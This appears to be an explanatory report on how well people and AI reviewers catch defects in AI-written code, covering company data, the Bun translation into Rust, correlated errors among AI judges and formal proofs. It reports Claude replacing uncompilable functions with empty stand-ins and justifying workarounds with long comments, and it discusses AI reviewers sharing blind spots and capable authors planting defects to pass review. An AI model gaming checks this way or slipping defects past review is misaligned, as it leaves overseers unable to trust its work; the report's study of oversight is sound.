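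In a survey for *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), one developer warned that reviewers may assume "the bot would have written it" if there were another issue. Too many false alarms can instead lead reviewers to ignore the tool's feedback, and a developer in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described people missing real issues for this reason. These are individual opinions and don't show how often either problem occurs.

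AI-suggested fixes can slow reviewers down. In late 2024, Meta ran a randomized trial of a tool that turned reviewers' comments into suggested fixes. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports that reviewers who saw the suggestions spent 5.5% longer looking at changes, because they felt responsible for checking the AI system's code as well as the author's. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the suggestions only to authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

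Reviewers who leave the search for defects to an AI system may get worse at it over time. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws this theory from developers' online comments, on the grounds that people learn to review through practice. The theory is plausible, but testing it would require following the same reviewers for years.

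## Human review of software written by AI

Several large software companies say that AI systems now write most of their new code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in October 2024. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that engineers then review the code. Anthropic's finance chief has said that Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*.

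Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell AI models. Thubron also points out that companies count different things, such as new code, code that reached users, or any work done with an AI system's help. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by the software company Sonar. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

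"Reviewed by engineers" could mean anything from a careful reading to a click on the approval button. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that many of their changes to public projects get no human review.

### Twice as many changes at one company

The most detailed figures on review inside a company come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of changes each engineer merged into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of who used two AI coding tools and how heavily.

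Active developers at the company submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using the tools. They adjusted for the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. If one developer's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a 25% increase (1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25).

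The main estimate was that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14% and 18% over the period, neither significant at the 5% level.

### Fewer comments from reviewers

The company's total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Review changed in both amount and kind:

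| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Any human review** | 89% | 68% |
| **A human review with a written comment** | 39% | 21% |
| **An automated AI review** | 19% | 84% |

Throughout the period, about half of all changes received a human approval with no comment. For every 1,000 changes before the increase, there were about 3,100 at the end. Of these, the number with a commented review rose from about 390 to 650, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 110 to 990. An approval without a comment doesn't prove that nobody read the change, since a careful reader may have nothing to add. But the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while roughly doubling their silent approvals, as we would expect if they had run out of time.

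Reviewers don't seem to have been more lenient with AI-authored changes. He et al. compared these with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. After the goal was in place, AI-authored changes were about as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process. That period includes waiting time, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading. Review probably became thinner because there were so many more changes, rather than because reviewers trusted AI.

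The AI reviewers may have made up for some or all of the lost human attention. One of the weaker models in the test by Yang and colleagues found 47.7% of known bugs. At that rate, an AI reviewer covering 84% of changes would catch 40% of such bugs. Human reviewers who caught half the bugs in the changes they commented on, and none in the others, would have caught about 20% even before the increase. It is unclear from the company's records whether its overall catch rate rose or fell.

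### Flat revert rates and slow defects

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers merged about the same share of changes as before, and the share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-authored change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general.

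Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds in the same analysis. Without access to the company's bug tracker, the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

A flat revert rate is reasonable evidence that the company didn't start merging many changes that immediately broke something. It is very weak evidence about defects that take years to surface, such as Heartbleed, because nobody reverts a change until they notice a problem. The share of AI-authored changes rose fastest after November 2025, so most of them had been in use for only a few months when the data ended.

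Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes, of which 200 are reverts and 20 introduce a vulnerability. AI then doubles the number of vulnerable changes to 40. If the vulnerabilities have a median lifetime of 4.7 years, as in Bommarito's sample of Linux software, and a constant chance of discovery, about 4% will be found within three months. On average, that is fewer than one of the 20 extra vulnerabilities. Even if developers revert the change that introduced it instead of writing a fix, reverts will rise only from 200 to 201.

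### How long it would take to read the changes

The average developer at this company changed 5,246 lines a month before the increase and 12,505 in April 2026. At an illustrative 200 to 400 lines an hour, one person would have needed 13 to 26 hours to read a colleague's monthly output once before the increase, and 31 to 63 hours in April 2026. Surveys cited by Czerwonka and colleagues found that developers at Microsoft spent about 26 hours a month on review. Reading all the changed code could therefore take more time than developers have traditionally spent on review, even if only one person reads each change and does so much faster than the 80 lines an hour at which Basili and Selby's professionals missed half of the defects.

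### Half a million lines in 11 days

The gap between writing and reading was much larger when Claude translated Bun into the programming language Rust in May 2026. Bun runs JavaScript programs and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he did this with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is the company's account of its own product.

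Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that leaves programmers to release memory themselves. Bun's programmers sometimes released it too early, twice or not at all. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner estimates that translating Bun into Rust would have taken three engineers a year. With up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, it took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices.

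At 200 to 400 lines an hour, reading the original program's 535,496 lines once would take about 1,340 to 2,680 hours. A person reading day and night for eleven days (264 hours) could have covered 10% to 20% of it. The new code was longer, with over a million lines added. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and a reviewer would need 3 to 6.5 hours to read one minute's output.

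Sumner therefore divided the checking:

| Checked by | What they checked |
|---|---|
| **Sumner** | The translation guide, the AI systems' output, whether the AI reviewers were catching mistakes, and "a lot of the code" beside the original |
| **AI reviewers** | Every line, with two copies of Claude looking for reasons why each change was wrong |
| **The compiler** | Whether the code followed Rust's rules, which at one point produced about 16,000 errors |
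| **Bun's existing tests** | Over a million expected results on each of three operating systems |

The AI reviewers saw each change without its author's reasoning. In one case, Claude's new code called another library to close a communication channel and then immediately freed the channel's memory. The library closes channels a moment after the call, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled, but an AI reviewer noticed the defect, a kind that human reviewers of Chromium OS often missed.

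Before merging, Sumner confirmed that every test passed and that none had been skipped. He read a sample of the code himself and relied on the tests and AI reviewers for the rest.

### The defects that appeared later

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. They had fixed all 19. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Here is a simplified version of one:

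`Zig: assert(insertStale(file) == expected)`

`Rust: debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)`

The two lines, one in Zig and one in Rust, match almost word for word. Each adds a file to a list and checks the result. Zig always runs the instruction inside the parentheses, but Rust deletes the whole line from the version that users receive. That version therefore never added the file, and a feature that updates web pages during development stopped working in some projects. The developers' version still worked. A person comparing the two lines would have to know this difference between the languages to find the defect.

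Another regression came from a placeholder value. The new code set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment marking the number as temporary. Two AI reviewers had checked every line, but the placeholder stayed in. As a result, Bun could store only 270,272 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some projects exceeded the limit.

Nineteen regressions come to about one for every 28,000 lines of the original code. This is a minimum, because Sumner counted them six weeks before the first stable release, which *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on 20 August. Bun's next release fixed another 202 issues, though not all of them came from the translation.

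The early security fixes are also hard to attribute. The digest *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026) reports that developers fixed 36 security issues in the week of the merge. *GC fixes, resolver hardening, and CI guardrails* (2026) reports that three weeks after the merge they were still closing gaps that could let the program use memory after freeing it. Neither digest separates defects that Claude introduced from those it copied.

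The translation also removed defects. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on Bun, found in its own tests that a memory leak and a database connection problem were gone.

The rewrite of Bun in another language is good evidence that one engineer can ship a very large amount of AI-written code without immediate disaster, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The old program defined what the new one should do, and its tests worked with either language. A team asking an AI system for a new product would have no existing program or tests to check it against. The new version of Bun is also too recent for anyone to know how many defects in it will take a long time to appear.

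### Experiments with AI labels

The recent experiments test whether reviewers behave differently when they believe AI wrote the code. To measure how well people review AI-written code, researchers could instead give them code containing defects made by AI systems, mixed with code containing similar defects made by humans.

In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label named a human or an AI as the author. They found no statistically supported effect of the label, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

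In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Labels identified some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all of the original code. Participants looked at a passage for longer when it had the label, by up to 60% for more complex code. Their eyes made jumps of similar length with and without the label, which the researchers take as a sign of equal thoroughness. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers didn't count how many the participants found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped.

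Experiments with older tools give mixed results. In a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labeled as machine-written. In 2024, Tang and colleagues found that telling students that code came from an AI model made them put more effort into some kinds of checking and improved some of their results. Perry and colleagues reported in 2023 that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in its security, but the experiment did not test review.

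None of these experiments gives a catch rate for defects that a current AI model made by itself. The CriticGPT test came closer because an AI model wrote the programs, but people inserted the bugs.

### The defects that AI and human authors leave

Catch rates from human-written code may not carry over easily to AI-written code, because AI systems and people make different mistakes. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) compares more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java from human developers and three AI models (ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder). The AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it had more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk vulnerabilities. The human-written code had more maintainability problems.

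Such a large comparison has to rely on automated classification, which works best for defects with a recognizable pattern, so it may provide little evidence about logic bugs like the photo-sharing service's missing ownership check. The models are also older than those companies use now, so the result doesn't show that current AI systems write less secure code than people do.

*An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites two smaller studies of early models. In one, Fan and colleagues found that code from OpenAI's Codex shared common mistakes with human code but also contained misleading names and irrelevant extra functions. In the other, Tambon and colleagues described ten patterns of AI bugs that differ from human ones. Reviewers who are used to their colleagues' mistakes may look for these bugs in the wrong places.

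People often quote failure rates for AI-written code without a human comparison. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security checks, with no improvement in newer or larger models. Even a rate this high can't show that AI systems do worse than people unless people attempt the same tasks.

### Whether fluent code makes reviewers less careful

Clear names, full comments and a well-written description used to take effort, so a reviewer could treat them as a sign of care. AI systems supply them whether or not the code is right. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, makes this argument about academic papers and proposes that reviewers mostly disregard the quality of the prose. The reasoning fits code well, but Kostakos did not test it experimentally, and reviewers can check code by running it.

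Some evidence suggests that explanations can hide bad code. During the Bun translation, Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify other workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours. AI reviewers in the test by Yang and colleagues also accepted misleading comments as true. Both examples concern AI readers, and people may be harder or easier to mislead. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research by Ji and colleagues in which developers trusted AI output too much, skipped critical review and rated that output as more secure than human-written code.

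Other evidence suggests that developers are wary. In a 2025 survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, 46% distrusted AI output and 33% trusted it, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025). Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners how they review human-authored and AI-authored changes. About 61% said they required more evidence for AI-authored changes. If they still had doubts, 44% would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19% for a human-authored one.

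These answers describe intentions, and they concern AI authorship rather than fluent writing. A reviewer who distrusts AI in general may still check less carefully when a change is clear and well explained. The label experiments didn't test this, because they changed the stated author but kept the code the same. A direct test would give reviewers two versions of a change with the same defect, one plain and one with polished, persuasive comments.

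Fluent code could also help reviewers. Singh and colleagues found that people accept more wrong revisions when code is complex, so simpler code should be easier to check. Reviewers can also compare the code with an accurate comment describing what it is supposed to do, much as Basili and Selby's readers used the specification.

A comment is less useful when it comes from the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose an AI system wrongly assumes that any logged-in user may edit a caption. Its code allows the edit, its comment describes this as intended, and its test confirms that the edit succeeds. A reviewer who only compares the three will find them consistent and miss the mistake. To catch it, the reviewer has to determine independently who should be allowed to edit the caption.

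Many reviewers seem to recognize this. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, 55% said that reasoning through critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve an AI-authored change, compared with 29% for a human-authored one. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-authored changes. Such reasoning takes time, and the reviewers in a study by He and colleagues each had about twice as many changes to handle as before.

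## What the findings imply when the author is more capable than the reviewer

When an AI system understands a problem better than its reviewers do, they will find it harder to work out independently what its code should do. The experiments on human review didn't test this situation, so applying their catch rates to it requires justification.

### From catch rates to more capable authors

The pessimistic version of the argument has three steps:

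1. Reviewers miss many ordinary mistakes by their peers.
2. A more capable author avoids the obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain are subtler.
3. Reviewers will therefore catch a smaller share of a more capable author's mistakes.

The experiments by Basili and Selby and by Braz and colleagues are strong evidence that reviewers miss many of their peers' mistakes.

The drop in the catch rate then follows from arithmetic, if the remaining mistakes really are subtler. Suppose reviewers find 70% of obvious defects and 20% of subtle ones. An ordinary author makes 60 obvious and 40 subtle defects. A more capable author avoids nine-tenths of the obvious ones and half of the subtle ones:

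| | Obvious defects | Subtle defects | Caught in review | Catch rate | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary author** | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| **More capable author** | 6 | 20 | 8 | 32% | 18 |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows, but their catch rate falls because a smaller share of the defects are easy to find. If the better author had avoided both kinds in the same proportion, the rate would have stayed at 50%. A lower catch rate doesn't have to mean worse software, since the better author's program ends up with fewer defects.

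### Whether a better author's mistakes are harder to notice

The best evidence that stronger authors make subtler mistakes comes from AI models that checked one another's answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge whether each answer was right. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B.

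Problem difficulty doesn't seem to explain the drop in detection, since the researchers used problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They found that weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the checker something to notice. Strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, so shared mistakes may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

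*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a similar result for difficult mathematics. All three models it examined as checkers found errors more easily in the weakest model's answers than in those of the other two. The weakest model accepted nearly everything, so it missed errors in the stronger models' work.

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a little evidence from code in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*. They gave 116 programming-contest problems to OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. A reviewing model then read each program without running it and returned it either unchanged or corrected. Without review, Codex solved 83 problems and Claude solved 106.

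When Codex reviewed its own work, it repaired 21 of its 33 failed programs (64%). When it reviewed Claude's work, it repaired only 3 of 10 (30%). This fits the pessimistic argument, but ten failures is a very small sample, and the problems Claude failed were probably harder.

A capable author can also make obvious mistakes, like the temporary placeholder that Claude left in Bun. If AI systems keep making careless mistakes alongside advanced work, reviewers will still have some easy defects to find.

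None of these studies measured human reviewers, so the claim that a more capable author's remaining mistakes are harder for people to notice has the least direct evidence of any step in the argument. People might do better than the AI checkers because they can run the code and know what its users need, or worse because they tire and read slowly.

People and AI models seem to share at least one weakness. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both had the most trouble noticing an omission in a chain of reasoning, and Heartbleed was also an omission.

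An experiment could test the uncertain step with fairly few resources. Researchers would collect real mistakes that weaker and stronger AI models had made on the same programming tasks, mix the faulty programs with correct ones, and count how many of the weaker and stronger models' mistakes developers found.

### Confirming a flaw that someone else has found

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, questions the pessimistic argument's assumption that people have to find the flaws themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he accepts that people would struggle to evaluate a whole codebase written by an AI model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if another model pointed out a possible bug, he would find it much easier to judge whether it is real than to discover it himself.

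Lippert, in *Analysis vs code review*, gives an example from his work on Coverity, a static analysis tool. This code is supposed to handle a failure by reporting it to the rest of the program:

`catch(Exception ex) { new WrapperException(ex); }`

The word `throw` is missing before `new`, so the program creates the error report, discards it and keeps running. In some of the code Lippert saw, that report should have stopped the program for security reasons.

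A programmer who knows about the mistake can confirm it in seconds, but few would notice it at the end of a hundred lines of other code. Coverity found a few cases of it per million lines. Some other defects took longer to confirm because developers had to search through many files to learn what the code did.

AI systems can also give evidence for the defects they suspect. *AI meets Cryptography 2*, by the security company zkSecurity, describes using the company's AI auditor on OpenVM, software that lets one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly. The auditor suggested that a flaw in one of OpenVM's libraries let a dishonest user pass off a false equation as true. zkSecurity's staff confirmed that an attacker could exploit the flaw. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but OpenVM fixed the flaw, which has a CVE number.

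A reviewer's ability to confirm a flaw doesn't depend much on who wrote the code. If a short input makes the program reveal someone's password, a reviewer can see the problem even when the author is a far better programmer. The reply is therefore persuasive for flaws that an AI reviewer can demonstrate.

People can agree on what a program does and still misjudge whether it is a defect. Lippert describes developers who agreed that their program used memory after releasing it but insisted that this wasn't a defect, because they expected the contents to be intact on the next line. Some refused to fix it. A reviewer needs to know enough to recognize why the demonstrated behavior is harmful.

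### What an AI reviewer's silence is worth

A single input can prove that a program has a defect, but proving that it has none can be extremely hard, because someone has to rule out a failure for every possible input.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. His examples include sudoku puzzles and a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write but only a short time to check. The sudoku example is sound because a finished grid has only 27 rows, columns and boxes to check. The Instagram example is weaker because a few minutes of use would show that the site saves captions but would probably not reveal that a stranger could edit them.

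Some properties are harder to verify than to achieve. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

When an AI reviewer reports nothing, the reader has to rely on its catch rate. Suppose 30 of 100 changes contain a serious defect, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. If it catches 70% of the defects, it passes 79 changes, of which 9 (11%) are faulty. If it catches 30%, it passes 91, of which 21 (23%) are faulty.

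Claude Mythos 5 missed about half of the known logic bugs in Anthropic's test, so a review in which it reported no bugs would have been weak evidence that such code was safe. The evidence may be even weaker if the same model wrote the code.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

An AI reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the AI author. If the same misunderstanding leads one model to write a defect and the other to overlook it, a person will see code that both models appear to support.

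Models agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites that paper's finding that when two models on a public leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time.

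*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even after adjusting for the agreement that higher accuracy produces. If this continues, a more capable AI reviewer will catch more defects overall but may add less when an equally capable model wrote the code.

A standard formula shows how much evidence shared errors remove. If k judges have an average correlation of r between their errors, they are worth about

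k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models labeled 1,000 pieces of text, and the average correlation was 0.391. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. All nine were wrong about the same 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

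*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Using models from different families, or giving them differently worded instructions, didn't eliminate the errors the judges shared.

People share mistakes too, though apparently fewer than AI models do in at least one task, forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between three AI models on 568 forecasting questions. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

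Models may be especially lenient toward their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had given them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept 50% to 79% of its own.

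### Shared mistakes in code

Two experiments measured shared failures directly in code, although findings from medical images and forecasts may not apply to programming. Both experiments concern N-version programming, in which several authors write the same program separately and the computer uses the answer that most versions give. This protects users only if the versions rarely fail on the same input.

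In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers working separately make independent mistakes. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile, based on the positions of points on a radar screen. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the mistakes had been independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, then ran the 48 that passed an initial test on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

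Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

Suppose the points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). They fit inside a circle of radius 5 centered at (5, 0), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would conclude that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

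Voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 inputs, while the average group of three failed on 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 programs averaged 173 failures. The share with no failures rose more modestly, from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Combining five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the gain fell below 30% of what was possible. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

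Writing a program differs from reviewing one, since a reviewer might recognize a mistake it would have made itself. Song tested review with 30 documents that contained 150 planted errors. A third were code, and the rest were tutorials and presentation scripts. According to Song's records, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 30 documents.

Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model paired with one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also had to discard some records of uncertain origin, and the remaining records for the same-model reviews don't include the model's original output.

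A model other than the one that wrote the code seems to be a useful reviewer, but people shouldn't treat its approval as independent confirmation. An AI reviewer may catch a smaller share of the defects in code written by the same or a similar model than in code written by humans.

### Fewer defects in more code

Another reply to the pessimistic argument is that users care about how many defects reach them, not the share that reviewers catch. A better author introduces fewer defects, so the software could become safer even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

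Xiang and colleagues' experiment supports this. Claude's programs solved 91.4% of the problems without review, and no combination of author and reviewer did better. Claude's review of its own work left the score unchanged, while Codex's review reduced it to 82.8% because Codex repaired three programs and broke 13. The researchers recommend submitting Claude's work without a review.

That advice applies to their setup, in which the reviewer had to return a complete program and so could replace working code. A human reviewer who only writes comments can't do the same damage directly. The problems were also short and self-contained, and the tests measured only correctness, not security.

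The number of defects left after review also depends on how much code there is:

residual defects = size × defect density × (1 − catch rate)

Defect density is the number of defects per thousand lines before review, so the size is also in thousands of lines. Here are three cases with invented numbers:

| | Lines | Defects per thousand lines | Defects before review | Catch rate | Residual defects |
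|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary author** | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 60% | 400 |
| **Better author, same size** | 100,000 | 2 | 200 | 30% | 140 |
| **Better author, larger program** | 1,000,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 30% | 1,400 |

If the program stays the same size, the better author leaves 140 defects instead of 400, even though the catch rate has halved. This supports the optimistic reply. But if the better author writes ten times as much code, 1,400 defects remain.

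To match the ordinary author's 400, the larger program would need a density of about 0.57 defects per thousand lines:

1,000 × 0.57 × 0.7 ≈ 400

For the same number of defects to get past review, the more capable author's defect density would have to be 17.5 times lower than the ordinary author's, because it writes ten times as many lines and reviewers miss 70% of its defects instead of 40%.

Reviewers find 600 defects in each program, but they miss 1,000 more in the larger one than in the ordinary author's. A manager who counted only the defects found would see no difference.

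The same-size case is the better comparison when an AI system replaces an existing program, as happened with Bun. The larger case fits a company that uses AI systems to write more software than before. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of changes tripled. Monperrus, one of the researchers who repeated the missile experiment, expects tired reviewers facing so many changes to start approving code without really checking it.

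More code doesn't always mean more danger, since a defect in a rarely used report matters less than one in a login page, and a million lines may do far more useful work than 100,000. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw, so a lower defect density is limited reassurance if the amount of exposed code grows faster than the density falls.

### Proof in place of reading

The most ambitious proposal is that people could state what the program must do and have a computer check whether it does, instead of relying on reading the code.

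Some companies try to do this with tests. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* describes StrongDM, a security software company. In February 2026, three of its engineers announced a way of working in which no person writes or reviews code. People write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores, while AI agents do the rest.

Tests can cover only some of a program's possible inputs. There are about 1.2 × 10^24 possible ten-byte files, so no one could test a program on all of them. Formal verification avoids this limit with a mathematical proof that covers every input.

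de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, argues that AI-written software needs such proofs. He is the chief architect of Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. He points to a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents in two weeks. It could compile working software, but nobody had proved that its output was always correct.

A proof is useful when the author is very capable, because people can rely on it without understanding how the author found it. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones. An AI system could write a proof too long for anyone to read, and the kernel would still reject it if a step were wrong. Lean (2026) lists several kernels by independent developers, so checking a proof with more than one can reveal a mistake in a kernel.

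### One proof and the bugs outside it

lean-zip shows what a proof can cover. AI agents translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved properties of the result. One of the main theorems says, in simplified form:

`decompress(compress(data)) = data`

This means that anyone who compresses and then decompresses a file will get the original back. The first published form applied to every file smaller than one gigabyte. In the form Lean showed in June 2026, the caller chooses the size limit.

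The theorem doesn't establish everything a user might want. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also doesn't cover how the program handles a malicious file that `compress` didn't produce. The project had other proofs and passed zlib's tests, but people still had to decide which properties were worth proving.

kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested what lay outside the proofs. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would reveal that the code was verified, and told a Claude agent to look for flaws. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which made more than 105 million attempts, and also used memory checkers and static analysis. It found no memory-safety errors in lean-zip's own code.

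It did find two bugs elsewhere:

- The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives read a length from the file and tried to set aside that much memory. A 156-byte file could claim to contain several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) and crash the program. The project had no proofs about this part.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, calculated the size of a memory area by adding 24 to the requested length. For the largest possible length, 2^64 − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The program then tried to read a huge amount of data into 23 bytes. The proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

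Both bugs came from using a length without adequate checks, as Heartbleed did. kirancodes compares the result with a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. Researchers found no bugs in its verified optimization code but found some in the unverified parts.

The experiment is good evidence that verification can remove whole classes of defects. But compression is a favorable case, because its definition of success is clear and fits on one line. A photo-sharing service has to follow many rules about accounts, privacy and payments, and its developers may never have written most of them down.

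A program without the ownership check could still be correctly proved to meet its specification if the specification allows any logged-in user to edit any caption. The reviewer would then read the specification instead of the code. The specification should be much shorter, but a person could still overlook a missing rule. Ron and colleagues found that even the missile program's specification, which researchers had used for decades, was ambiguous about how to compare certain angles.

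### Accidental and deliberate defects

These estimated catch rates are all averages over mistakes by authors who wanted their code to work, or over defects that experimenters chose to represent such mistakes. They don't apply to an author who wants a defect to pass review.

Even in Basili and Selby's short programs, some defects were much easier to find than others. Accidental defects will include both kinds, but someone who plants a defect can choose one that is hard to find, so the average detection rate could greatly overstate reviewers' chance of catching it. The xz Utils backdoor, discovered in 2024, shows that people deliberately put harmful code into widely used software.

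An author's capability and intentions are separate questions. A very capable AI system with no harmful aim will still make accidental mistakes. Better evidence about catch rates would help people estimate how many remain, but it couldn't show that a system has no harmful aim. The residual-defects formula doesn't help with deliberate defects either, because a single one can matter more than hundreds of accidental defects, and a low density of accidental defects doesn't make a deliberate one less likely.

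The replies to the pessimistic argument also change when defects are deliberate. A more capable author may make fewer accidental mistakes but could still insert defects on purpose. A demonstrated flaw is equally convincing whether or not the author intended it. But when an AI reviewer finds nothing, that is weaker evidence that the code is sound, because the reviewer's catch rate also comes mostly from accidental defects.

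Formal proof holds up best, because a kernel checks each step the same way no matter who wrote it. But people would have to write the specification themselves or check it very carefully, since they couldn't trust such an author to state everything the program must never do.
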